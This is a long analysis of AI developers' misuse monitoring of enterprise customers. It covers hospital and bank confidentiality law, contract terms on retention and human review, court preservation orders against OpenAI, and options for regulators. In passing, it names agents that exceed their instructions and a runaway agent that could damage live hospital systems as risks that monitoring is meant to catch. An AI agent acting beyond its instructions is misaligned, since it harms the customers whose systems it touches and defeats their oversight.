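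The developer has less freedom. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act allows disclosure but does not require it, so it does not override the developer's agreement with the hospital. Unless the agreement covers emergencies, the developer should call the hospital and let the hospital call the police.

That advice fails if the hospital is the wrongdoer. Under HIPAA's whistleblower rule, a supplier, like an employee, can take patient information to a health oversight agency or its own lawyer if it believes in good faith that the hospital is breaking the law or endangering people. The rule does not cover disclosure to a newspaper or other victims. It is also of little use to a developer that has never seen the conversation.

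If an alert leads a US bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank may not tell the developer that it has done so. Even the bank's one-word verdict on an alert, which helps the developer correct its classifier, could reveal a SAR. If the bank normally answers "confirmed" or "false alarm" but writes "no comment" whenever it has filed a SAR, the developer could soon work out which alerts led to one. The bank should therefore base its answer only on whether the alert was right.

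### A warning that the bank cannot explain

Suppose a thief uses a key stolen from a US bank to plan attacks on six payroll companies. The bank gets the full alert, while the developer learns only that it is a severe cyber case. The bank revokes the key, and its analysts find the companies' names in the stored prompts. The developer asks for the names so it can warn all six before Friday, when they pay their clients' staff.

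Meanwhile, the bank's investigators find that money from an earlier theft went into an account controlled by the finance director of one of the six companies. The bank files a SAR that names the director. If the developer warns that company, the director may read the warning, move the money and destroy evidence. The bank could ask the developer to leave the company out, but the developer would want to know why, and an honest answer would reveal the report. If the bank refuses to share any names, the developer can't warn the other five companies, and the thief may steal from them on Friday.

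The bank can share the facts of the attack as long as those facts do not reveal the report. It could give the developer all six names, the thief's network addresses and the hashes of the malware, and ask that each warning go only to the company's head of security. Because the request is the same for all six, it does not single out the director. The bank may also tell the FBI everything, including that it filed a SAR, and agents could approach the sixth company themselves.

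This reduces the danger but does not remove it. The head of security at the sixth company might show the warning to the finance director, who would have to approve any delay to Friday's payments. The FBI might want that company's warning held back for a few days, which would leave its clients' staff exposed to the theft. If the developer had already found the six names in another customer's traffic, it could send its own warnings without asking the bank, and the bank could not tell the developer why it should wait.

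## What should the contract between developer and customer say?

The bank and the developer could have agreed, before the theft, who would warn other victims and what the bank could withhold without giving a reason. Vendors' standard terms rarely go into such detail, so a customer that can't negotiate its own has to pick the vendor whose terms come closest to what it needs.

The table covers the clauses that decide how misuse monitoring works in practice. The middle terms are suggestions, not wording from any vendor's contract.

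| Clause | What the developer wants | What the customer wants | A workable middle term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Freedom to look for new threats | To know what the software looks for | A closed list: stolen credentials, cyberattacks, weapons work, fraud, and agents that exceed their instructions |
| Content and derived data | To keep scores and statistics | No leaks through summaries | Written summaries get the same protection as prompts; the developer may keep bare counts and scores |
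| Retention | Enough history to find slow attacks | As few copies as possible | Full text for 30 days, and longer only for a case that someone has opened |
| Human review | To confirm real misuse | No outside readers | The customer reviews first; the developer reads only if the customer agrees, fails to answer within a day, or is itself the suspect |
| Reviewers | To use its normal team | People whom sector rules allow to see the records | A small group of employees, screened to the customer's standard and working in agreed countries |
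| Subcontractors | To change suppliers freely | No surprises | A published list, 30 days' notice of changes, and no outside reviewers without consent |
| Audit | To keep customers out of a system that holds other customers' data | Evidence that the limits work | A yearly outside audit, the customer's own access records, and an inspection after any breach |
| Breach notice | Time to find out what happened | Time to react | A first warning within 24 hours, with details to follow |
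| Restricting access | To stop harm at once | To keep working | One key or person first; the whole organisation only if that would not stop serious harm |
| Appeal | To keep its detection methods secret | A quick answer from a person | A decision by a person within two working days; a successful appeal also clears the record |
| Deletion | To keep evidence of misuse | Nothing left behind | Deletion within 30 days of the contract's end, and at once for false alarms, with a written list of anything kept |

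A list of purposes is closed only if it contains no words such as "including". The list should also state whether the developer may train its classifiers on flagged content, because "improving safety" could be read to permit this.

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) advises buyers to ask separately about derived data, including metadata, safety signals and telemetry (automatic measurements of how customers use a service), because a promise about prompts may not cover it.

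Retention periods often have open-ended exceptions. OpenAI may keep abuse monitoring logs beyond 30 days if this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". That is a fair reason, but a contract could require a manager to renew each extension in writing every 60 days.

According to OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, at least some of the company's outside moderators receive only flagged content and keep samples only during the review. A bank would still have to bar them from seeing suspicious activity reports.

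The 24-hour warning matters most to hospitals. HIPAA gives a supplier up to 60 days to report a breach, which is too long to wait if someone has stolen the hospital's key.

### When a more capable model arrives

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate a model as a Covered Model, then store and review what customers send to it. The clause overrides any promise of zero data retention (ZDR). A hospital that negotiated ZDR in 2025 and accepts these terms has agreed to lose it for any model Anthropic designates. The clause sets no notice period and doesn't limit designation to new models, though Anthropic appears to have designated only new ones so far.

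Anthropic has a good reason to want this power. Nobody signing a three-year contract can know what models will be able to do in its third year, and a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release. But the hospital needs time to prepare for changes. If its privacy office takes 60 days to assess a change and its programmers need another 30 to adapt, a month's notice would force the hospital to stop using the model or break its own rules.

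The contract could let the developer immediately block a type of request or switch off a feature in an emergency, but require 90 days' notice before the developer starts storing or reading the hospital's content. This would protect the public at once without suddenly changing who can see patients' notes. During those 90 days, however, the developer would be worse at spotting slow attacks.

New models should also be switched off until the customer approves them, so that an employee can't accept new terms just by selecting a model from a menu. New terms should never apply to prompts the customer has already sent. The right to decline a new model is worth little if the developer retires the old one a month later, so the contract should require the developer to keep an older model available for perhaps a year or refund prepaid fees.

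In August OpenAI promised customers early updates and "the time and support customers need to plan ahead". A contract would specify how many days' notice they get.

### When a court wants the logs

A court can order a developer to keep data it would otherwise delete, as happened to OpenAI in the *New York Times* case. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused the news organisations' request that OpenAI preserve all its output logs. Wang asked whether OpenAI could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said that it would keep those chats. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

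OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to reconsider the order to preserve user data, but he refused. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein accepted the inference that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. A hospital's prompts could therefore stay on OpenAI's servers because other users might delete evidence of infringement.

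According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the preservation order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan and API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not affect ZDR customers, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve, or ChatGPT Enterprise customers, because the court clarified on 27 May that the order excluded them.

The two sides negotiated an end to the general duty to preserve logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended it on 26 September, 136 days after it began. OpenAI no longer had to keep logs from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but it had to keep the rest of what it had already set aside. It also had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90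 web domains the news organisations had named. A US hospital that used the ordinary API that summer may still have patient notes in the preserved data. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open that data.

Preserved logs can later become evidence. In January 2026 Judge Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million chat logs in copyright litigation, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had offered to search for the relevant conversations instead. The 20 million logs were consumer chats with identifying details removed, not business customers' API traffic. In March Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In early November the publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting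 for a ruling on the main claims, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

A developer wants to obey courts without fighting a separate battle for each customer, while a customer wants to hear of an order in time to object. A reasonable clause would require the developer to:

- tell the customer within two working days, unless the law forbids it (OpenAI's public explanation is dated 23 days after the order);
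- ask the court to exclude regulated customers, or to accept a smaller sample;
- store preserved content separately and never use it for monitoring or training;
- let the customer switch to ZDR, or leave without penalty, while the order lasts;
- delete the content when the order ends, and confirm this in writing.

A developer can credibly ask a judge to exclude a hospital's logs only if it can separate them from other customers' logs. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product.

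### When someone else sells the model

A hospital that buys a note-writing product may have a contract only with the product's maker. The maker buys access to the underlying AI model from a cloud provider, which gets it from the model's developer. Each contract binds only the parties that signed it.

Anthropic says it is not responsible for the cloud platforms that sell its models. It also says it cannot see what customers send to Claude on Bedrock or Google's platform, except with Covered Models. Anthropic would handle data from those models under its own data processing agreement, and the customer has to confirm this to the cloud provider. But AWS now says it shares no content with model developers. A bank could have agreed to a data flow that its cloud provider says does not happen. The bank should ask both companies to state in writing that the stricter document applies.

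Customers get less notice of a change when each company in the supply chain takes time to pass the notice on. Suppose the developer gives the cloud provider 30 days' notice, the cloud provider takes 10 days to tell the product's maker, and the maker takes 15 days to tell the hospital. The hospital then has five days before the change. If the cloud provider and the maker each had to pass the notice on within two days, the hospital would have at least 26.

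"Customer-held" storage can also mean storage held by the product's maker. In Anthropic's announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the coding company Cognition says its customers' data will "never leave our side", which suggests that Cognition would hold the records. For a hospital using such a product, the log would move from one outside company to another. The hospital needs to know whose cloud account holds the records, who controls the keys and who receives the alerts.

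If 200 hospitals use the product through one developer account, an alert may not show which hospital it concerns, and a suspension would cut off all 200. The contract should require a separate key or identifier for each hospital.

HIPAA and the GDPR already require suppliers to impose equivalent limits on subcontractors that handle patients' data. The hospital could also ask the developer for a short letter that lets the hospital directly enforce the limits on human review and deletion. A standard letter is more realistic than a full contract, because developers won't want to negotiate with thousands of companies they have never dealt with.

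Even good contracts may not cover every company that handles the data. OpenAI warns that when a model uses an outside tool server, the server's operator applies its own retention policy. The hospital may have no contract with that operator.

### Who pays when the customer holds the records?

Under EFS, the customer, not Anthropic, pays the cloud provider's charges, which are small. At typical list prices of about two US cents per gigabyte stored and nine cents per gigabyte moved, the bank in the earlier example would pay about $82 a month to store its 30-gigabyte log and have it reread daily. Staff cost far more, since ten alerts a day at half an hour each would take an analyst five hours.

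The customer may also take on legal duties. OpenAI makes zero data retention (ZDR) customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of them.

**Lawsuits.** US courts can order a party to produce relevant records in its "possession, custody, or control". In a July 2026 motion to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say OpenAI denied having such control over enterprise ChatGPT logs. If a developer doesn't control the logs, its customer probably does. A patient who sues over a missed diagnosis could then demand the hospital's monitoring records, including what the doctor asked the model. Once the hospital expects a lawsuit, it has to stop the relevant records from being deleted after 30 days.

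The hospital might also hold records it can't read, if decrypting them needs the developer's system as well as its own key. The contract should oblige the developer to help decrypt them when a court requires it. It should also bar the developer from retrieving records for any purpose except automated analysis. Otherwise, someone suing the developer could argue that the developer also has control of the hospital's records.

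If an intruder copies the developer's log, the hospital may have to notify its patients, but it can try to recover the cost from the developer. If the intruder copies the hospital's own store, the hospital may have to cover the cost itself. A sensible contract would make each side pay for the failures it could have prevented. The hospital would pay if it left its storage open to the internet, and the developer would pay if its analysis software leaked the data it processed. The hospital would be responsible for a stolen key until it told the developer to disable it, and the developer would be responsible from then on. The developer is unlikely to promise to detect every attack, so the hospital should plan for some to be missed.

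A limit on liability can make these promises nearly worthless. For services in beta, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, whichever is less. EFS was in public beta in late November. If that limit applies to EFS and Anthropic's software were to leak the records of 21,000 patients, Anthropic would owe at most $1,000, which is less than five cents per patient. A hospital should have this limit removed in writing before it connects its storage. Developers are unlikely to accept unlimited liability, so a common compromise is a separate, higher limit for data breaches, such as several times the annual fees.

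### What no contract can do

A contract between a hospital and a developer cannot override a statute. It cannot excuse the developer from a legal duty to report apparent child abuse material, or give the developer's reviewers access to records that the law bars them from seeing.

The contract cannot bind anyone who has not signed it. OpenAI's promises to its API customers about deletion did not bind the news organisations or the judge. Similarly, if a drug company has given a hospital unpublished trial results in confidence, the hospital's contract with a developer does not change its duty of confidence to the drug company.

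A contract also can't prove that anyone is obeying it, so the hospital still needs access logs, tests or attestation.

### One hospital system, three sets of terms

Suppose a US hospital system uses Claude in three departments. Fifty programmers use it to maintain the hospitals' software, doctors use it to draft notes on 700 patients a day, and a laboratory uses it to study drug-resistant infections, partly with a drug company's unpublished data. A contract with the same terms for all three would either put the patients' notes into a monitoring log or deny the programmers and researchers the strongest model.

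| | Programming | Clinical notes | Infection research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable | An older Claude model | Claude Fable |
| Content | Source code and invented test patients | Real patients' records | Laboratory data without patients' names |
| Storage for monitoring | Anthropic's 30-day log | None (ZDR) | The hospital's own storage |
| Anthropic's staff may read | Flagged content | Nothing | Flagged content, after the hospital's biosafety officer has seen it |
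| First response to suspected misuse | Disable the key | Block one user | Pause one project |
| Notice before terms change | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days, plus the drug company's consent |

For programming, the hospital can accept Anthropic's log. The programmers' agents can change live hospital systems, so a stolen key or a runaway agent could do great damage, and source code is less sensitive than a patient's chart. The hospital should still switch on the HIPAA configuration for Claude Code, because a programmer will eventually paste in a real record to find a bug. The contract should require any Anthropic reviewer who finds patient data to stop reading, tell the hospital and delete the copy.

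**Clinical notes.** A hospital probably doesn't need the most capable model to draft discharge summaries. If it uses an older model under zero data retention (ZDR) and Anthropic's health agreement, up to 21,000 patients' notes stay out of any 30-day log. Anthropic's standard ZDR terms allow it to keep flagged notes, so the hospital has to add a clause to the contract that prohibits this. The hospital gives up detection of misuse across many requests, which matters less for an application that only drafts notes.

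For research, the hospital might want more outside review, because its security analysts could not easily recognise a dangerous question about antibiotic resistance. It could therefore turn on customer-held storage under EFS without turning on fully automated review. It would need the drug company's permission before Anthropic's staff read any of the trial data.

The laboratory should also avoid depending on models that require special access. Anthropic offers some restricted models through trusted access programmes, and it can suspend a customer's place in them "with notice, if any". A study that needed such a model could lose it halfway through.

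The hospital needs three separate accounts, partly because Anthropic does not normally offer ZDR where staff can access a Covered Model. Anthropic's standard terms already come close to what the programmers need, and for the notes the hospital mainly has to get one exception removed. No standard offer meets the laboratory's needs. The hospital probably won't get every term it asks for, so it should concentrate its bargaining on the laboratory account.

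## What could regulators do that contracts cannot?

Regulators and lawmakers can do things that a hospital could not achieve by negotiating harder. Regulators can inspect a developer that won't let its customers do so, and they can tell every bank or hospital at once what they will accept. Lawmakers can go further and allow a reviewer to see records that the law now bars them from seeing.

### What supervisors can already do

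Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities can designate a technology supplier as a critical third party and oversee it directly. They look at how many firms depend on the supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities start from the registers of contracts that financial firms keep. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

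Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme, but there is no timetable. A supplier can also apply to be designated.

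For now, the authorities' power depends on where a bank buys its model. AWS runs the misuse monitoring of Claude Fable on Bedrock, so the authorities could ask AWS how the monitoring works. If the bank buys Fable from Anthropic, Anthropic does the monitoring, and the authorities have no direct power over it.

One of the three authorities acts as "lead overseer" for each designated supplier. Under the EU regulation, the overseer can demand documents, enter premises and copy records. If the supplier refuses, the overseer can charge it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year would pay at most €1 million a day, or about €180 million over six months.

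But the overseer cannot fine a supplier that cooperates with an inspection and then ignores the recommendations. Suppose the overseer recommends that a developer's staff stop reading banks' flagged prompts. The developer has 60 days to agree or explain why not. The overseer can publicise an inadequate explanation, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to suspend the service. Suspension would put pressure on the developer, but the lending officer would also lose access to the model.

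In the UK, the Treasury designates critical suppliers and three financial regulators oversee them. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, counts nine designated suppliers by 17 November, none of which is a specialist AI developer. The regulators can make and enforce rules for these suppliers, which is a stronger power than issuing recommendations under DORA. However, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), their oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. A rule about who may read a draft merger agreement fits that purpose less well than a rule about recovering from a cyberattack.

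A bank also can't cite a supplier's designation as evidence that its own data are safe. The minister responsible told Parliament that designation implies no judgement on a supplier's "quality, security or reliability", according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US bank agencies examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks, much as if the bank did the work itself. The agencies don't have to designate a company first. They already examine significant suppliers, according to Covington's *OCC RFI on Community Bank Engagement with Core and Essential Service Providers* (2025). Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon cloud site in Virginia in 2019. No agency appears to have announced an examination of Anthropic or OpenAI, but agencies normally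 keep examinations confidential, so one may have taken place.

The US health department can also audit suppliers. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 41 business associates for compliance with HIPAA, so it could audit an AI developer that has signed a business associate agreement.

No financial or health authority appears to have said publicly whether a 30-day log, human review by the developer or customer-held monitoring is acceptable. In June 2026 US examiners were asking banks how they use AI vendors, protect client data and deal with subcontractors, and whether they have "kill switches", but were not yet telling banks what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The agencies had said in April that they planned a formal request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents (The Daily Record, 2026).

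### Five things regulators and lawmakers could do

The table rates five possible measures against the three tests that any arrangement has to pass. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried any of the five on AI misuse monitoring.

| Measure | Does detection survive? | Does the content stay confidential? | Who has to act? | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Yes, if it sets a minimum | Yes, within existing law | The customer, under clearer rules | No |
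| Pooled audit | Yes, and banks could measure it | Yes, if the auditors use invented files | The developer, on the auditors' findings | Mostly no |
| Cleared independent reviewer | Better for rare threats | Partly, since one more outsider reads some content | The reviewer | For some records |
| Legal exception for sharing signals | Better against attackers who move between customers | Yes, if it excludes free text | Whoever receives the warning | Yes, outside cybersecurity |
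| Access tiers | At risk if a trusted customer's key is stolen | Yes, for customers that qualify | A named officer at the customer | No |

### Joint guidance on acceptable monitoring

Financial, health and data protection authorities could publish a joint document stating which kinds of monitoring they accept. They could accept real-time scanning that stores no data, and analysis of records held by the customer if the software can send out only limited alerts. They could also list the records that a developer's staff may never read, such as suspicious activity reports (SARs). The document should also set a minimum level of detection, because otherwise a bank could use its privacy rules as a reason to switch monitoring off.

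The closest precedent is the US agencies' September 2026 statement on what banks may tell customers about suspected fraud. The agencies clarified how a secrecy rule applies but did not change it.

Guidance cannot override a statute. European authorities cannot waive Article 9 of the GDPR, and a German prosecutor could still charge a doctor who had followed a regulator's advice. But many of the open questions are about what terms such as "necessary" or "proper management and administration" mean. On these questions, a hospital mainly wants to know whether the health department would take action against it, and the department can tell it.

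Guidance is also the quickest of the five. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports a call for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers to the cyber threat. When vendors' terms change every few weeks, advice about named products would soon be out of date, so the guidance should describe who stores and reads the data.

### One audit for many customers

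A group of banks could appoint one team to inspect a developer and share the team's report, instead of each bank asking for its own inspection. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, made up of European banks and insurers, audited Google Cloud this way in 2020. DORA also allows several banks to test a shared supplier's defences together.

A joint test could measure detection rates, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published. If one bank ran 15 harmless imitations of slow attacks and the monitoring caught 11, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 89%, too wide a range to be much use. If 20 banks each ran 15 and the monitoring caught 220 of the 300, the plausible range would narrow to 68% to 78%. The testers could use invented client files, so nobody would have to see real ones.

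If a shared audit misses a way for engineers to read stored prompts, all 20 banks relying on it will believe there isn't one. Separate audits might catch the mistake, but most of the banks would probably never get one. Changing the auditors every few years would reduce the risk at little cost.

Supervisors could also use the results, since DORA lets the lead overseer take outside certificates and audit reports into account. A certificate should name the version of the monitoring system that the auditors tested and expire when the developer makes a major change to the system.

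### A reviewer cleared to see the records

Regulators could approve independent reviewers to handle the few alerts that a customer can't judge or shouldn't judge alone. A reviewer would work inside the customer's systems, read the flagged conversation and tell the developer only whether the misuse was real. A hospital could call on a biologist to assess a question about viruses. In the earlier example of the bank that spied on a journalist, the reviewer could reopen the closed case.

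UK regulators already have a similar power, though they use it for broader investigations. They can require a financial firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", an independent expert whom they approve or appoint. They can require the same of a critical third party. The firm under review pays for the report, but it can't quietly replace an expert whose findings it dislikes.

Regulatory approval alone would not give a reviewer access to every record. US tax returns and some addiction treatment records have their own access rules, so lawmakers would have to add the reviewer to the list of people allowed to see them. A European reviewer would need a legal basis for reading patients' data.

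Even a reviewer with legal access is another outsider reading confidential material, and the workload could grow quickly. If 500 hospitals each referred two alerts a week and each alert took 45 minutes to review, the work would take 750 hours a week and require about 20 full-time specialists. Limiting referrals to severe alerts and cases that implicate the customer's management would reduce both the cost and the intrusion. Outside review is the only one of the five measures that directly addresses a customer that approves its own misuse.

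### A legal exception for sharing warnings

A developer, a cloud provider and a bank may each hold one piece of evidence about the same thief. A legal exception could let them exchange a short list of signals, such as malware hashes, network addresses and identifiers of stolen keys, without fear of lawsuits.

Since 2001, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act has allowed US banks and other financial institutions that register with FinCEN to tell each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. The law protects them from liability if they check that the recipient has registered too, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. An AI developer isn't an eligible financial institution, so it cannot join.

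The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers more kinds of companies. It protects businesses that share technical signs of an attack. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, an exemption from freedom of information requests and protection for legally privileged material. Before sharing, a business must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

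In the earlier payroll example, the Act could protect the bank and the developer when they pass on technical details of the attack. AWS, Google and Anthropic could also use it to work out that one attacker had used stolen keys on all three services. But the Act is about cybersecurity, so it would not cover a search for people planning to culture a virus, or a dating fraud that involved no break-in.

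The Act's protections are also due to expire on 11 December 2026, when a stopgap extension ends (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). The Act already lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026 (CNAS, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*, 2026). Business groups want Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A contract that relies on the Act should therefore specify what the parties will do if the Act lapses again.

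In the EU, Article 45 of DORA allows financial firms to exchange information, including signs of a break-in, attackers' methods and security alerts, within trusted communities (Advisera, *Full Text of DORA Regulation*). The firms must still follow data protection law.

A list of permitted signals could easily grow, with fraud added one year and political extremism the next. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by writing the permitted fields into the statute and banning free text. Unlike a hash, a free-text description can contain a patient's history.

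### Fewer inspections for customers that accept more duties

Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected customers more privacy or more capable models, but the companies set the conditions and can turn applicants away. Regulators could publish the conditions instead, so that any organisation that met them would qualify.

A vetted hospital might have to tag every request with an identifier tied to one person, answer severe alerts within an hour, and accept unannounced tests. In return, the developer's staff would not read the hospital's prompts, and the hospital would keep the monitoring records in its own storage. The tests would have to be frequent enough, perhaps monthly, to reveal a careless team.

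Customs authorities have made this kind of bargain for decades. Since 2001, US importers have been able to join a programme that gives them fewer cargo inspections if they secure their supply chains and let officials check them. Fewer inspections give smugglers a reason to hide drugs in a trusted company's lorry, and someone stealing access to an AI system would similarly prefer a vetted hospital's key.

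The privileges should therefore reduce the number of people who read the hospital's prompts, but not the amount of automated scanning. A vetted hospital's traffic would pass through the same classifiers as everyone else's, and a suspected stolen key would still be blocked immediately.

### Small banks and clinics

Access tiers could leave small institutions with the least privacy. If the extra duties cost $150,000 a year, a bank with 10,000 staff would pay $15 per employee, and a clinic with 20 would pay $7,500. The clinic would probably stay on the standard terms, so the developer could keep reading its flagged patient notes while the bank's files stayed private.

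Regulators could let small institutions meet the conditions together. A hospital association could run the storage for 100 clinics and employ an analyst to answer their alerts at night. It would become a business associate of every clinic and would need to keep their records separate so that one break-in didn't expose them all.

US bank supervisors have a particular reason to help. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, has said they are focused on technology suppliers because smaller banks may depend on the same ones, according to PwC's *FinReg Our Take* (2026). In 2025 the OCC asked whether it should share parts of its supplier examinations with more banks, and whether someone should certify that suppliers offer fair contract terms. Covington expects debate over whether the OCC has the power to pursue some of its ideas. A community bank with no bargaining power would gain more from an examiner's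 findings on a developer's log than from another list of questions to send the developer.

Guidance and pooled audits are the better starting point for small institutions, because a clinic can follow published guidance for free and large banks can pay most of an audit's cost. But someone has to require the large banks to share the results.

### When regulators want different things

Suppose a financial supervisor responds to a slow attack on several banks by asking a developer to keep full prompts for 90 days. A data protection authority then finds that 30 days was already too long. The developer can't satisfy both, and a bank that follows one regulator may have to justify that to the other.

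In the EU, a third authority, the European Commission, also oversees AI developers. In August 2026 it used its AI Act powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Two years earlier, a policy-maker had warned that the Commission's new role could conflict with the European Central Bank's supervision of banks' models (Clancy (2024), *Europe's new AI Act threatens supervisory 'chaos' for banks*). If DORA's authorities designate Anthropic or OpenAI, they should have to consult the data protection authorities before recommending longer storage.

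Outside the EU, the lead overseer may inspect premises only if the supplier consents and the local authority doesn't object. In January, risk managers were already asking how far DORA's third-party list reached into the US (Clancy and Pielichata (2026), *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*). Overseeing a developer whose investigators and detection engineers work in San Francisco would be harder still.

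EU and UK financial authorities signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026, so they could coordinate their inspections of a supplier they both oversee. Health and data protection authorities did not sign it, so the agreement would not settle how long a developer may keep a patient's notes.

### Could safety monitoring become state surveillance?

A log of what doctors, bankers and officials ask an AI model would be valuable to an intelligence agency or a tax authority. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid order can obtain data that a US company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Oversight meant to protect client files could also expose them to more people, because DORA lets the overseer's inspectors examine and copy a supplier's data.

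US constitutional law may offer less protection than customers expect. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people had no constitutional claim to privacy in the records their bank kept about them. Two years later, Congress gave bank customers some protection by statute. Courts have not settled how far the Court's reasoning in *Miller* applies to prompts stored by an AI developer.

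Compulsory monitoring could also make prosecutions harder. If a law required developers to search every prompt for crimes, a court might treat them as agents of the police, who generally need a warrant. US child abuse law reduces this risk by not requiring companies to search.

A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials can test an unreleased model without seeing any customers' prompts, so early testing is much less intrusive than reading logs of their use.

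The concern is that the government could ask for more, including customer data. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by Lawfare, describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. A developer that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model may find it hard to refuse an informal request for such data. Nothing public suggests that officials have made such a request. But outsiders can't check, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

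Lawmakers could reduce the danger by giving supervisors counts and test results instead of prompts, and by requiring a court order to see the content of a named account. They could bar agencies from using shared misuse signals for tax or immigration enforcement. Developers could publish how many government requests they receive, as many technology companies already do.

Customer-held storage would also help, because an agency that wanted the monitoring records of 500 hospitals would normally have to approach each one, and any of them could object. But the developer's detection software can read all 500 stores, so a government could try to order the developer to add a search for, say, patients asking about abortion. The hospitals might never notice the change. An independent inspector who had to approve each new version of the software would have a chance to find it.
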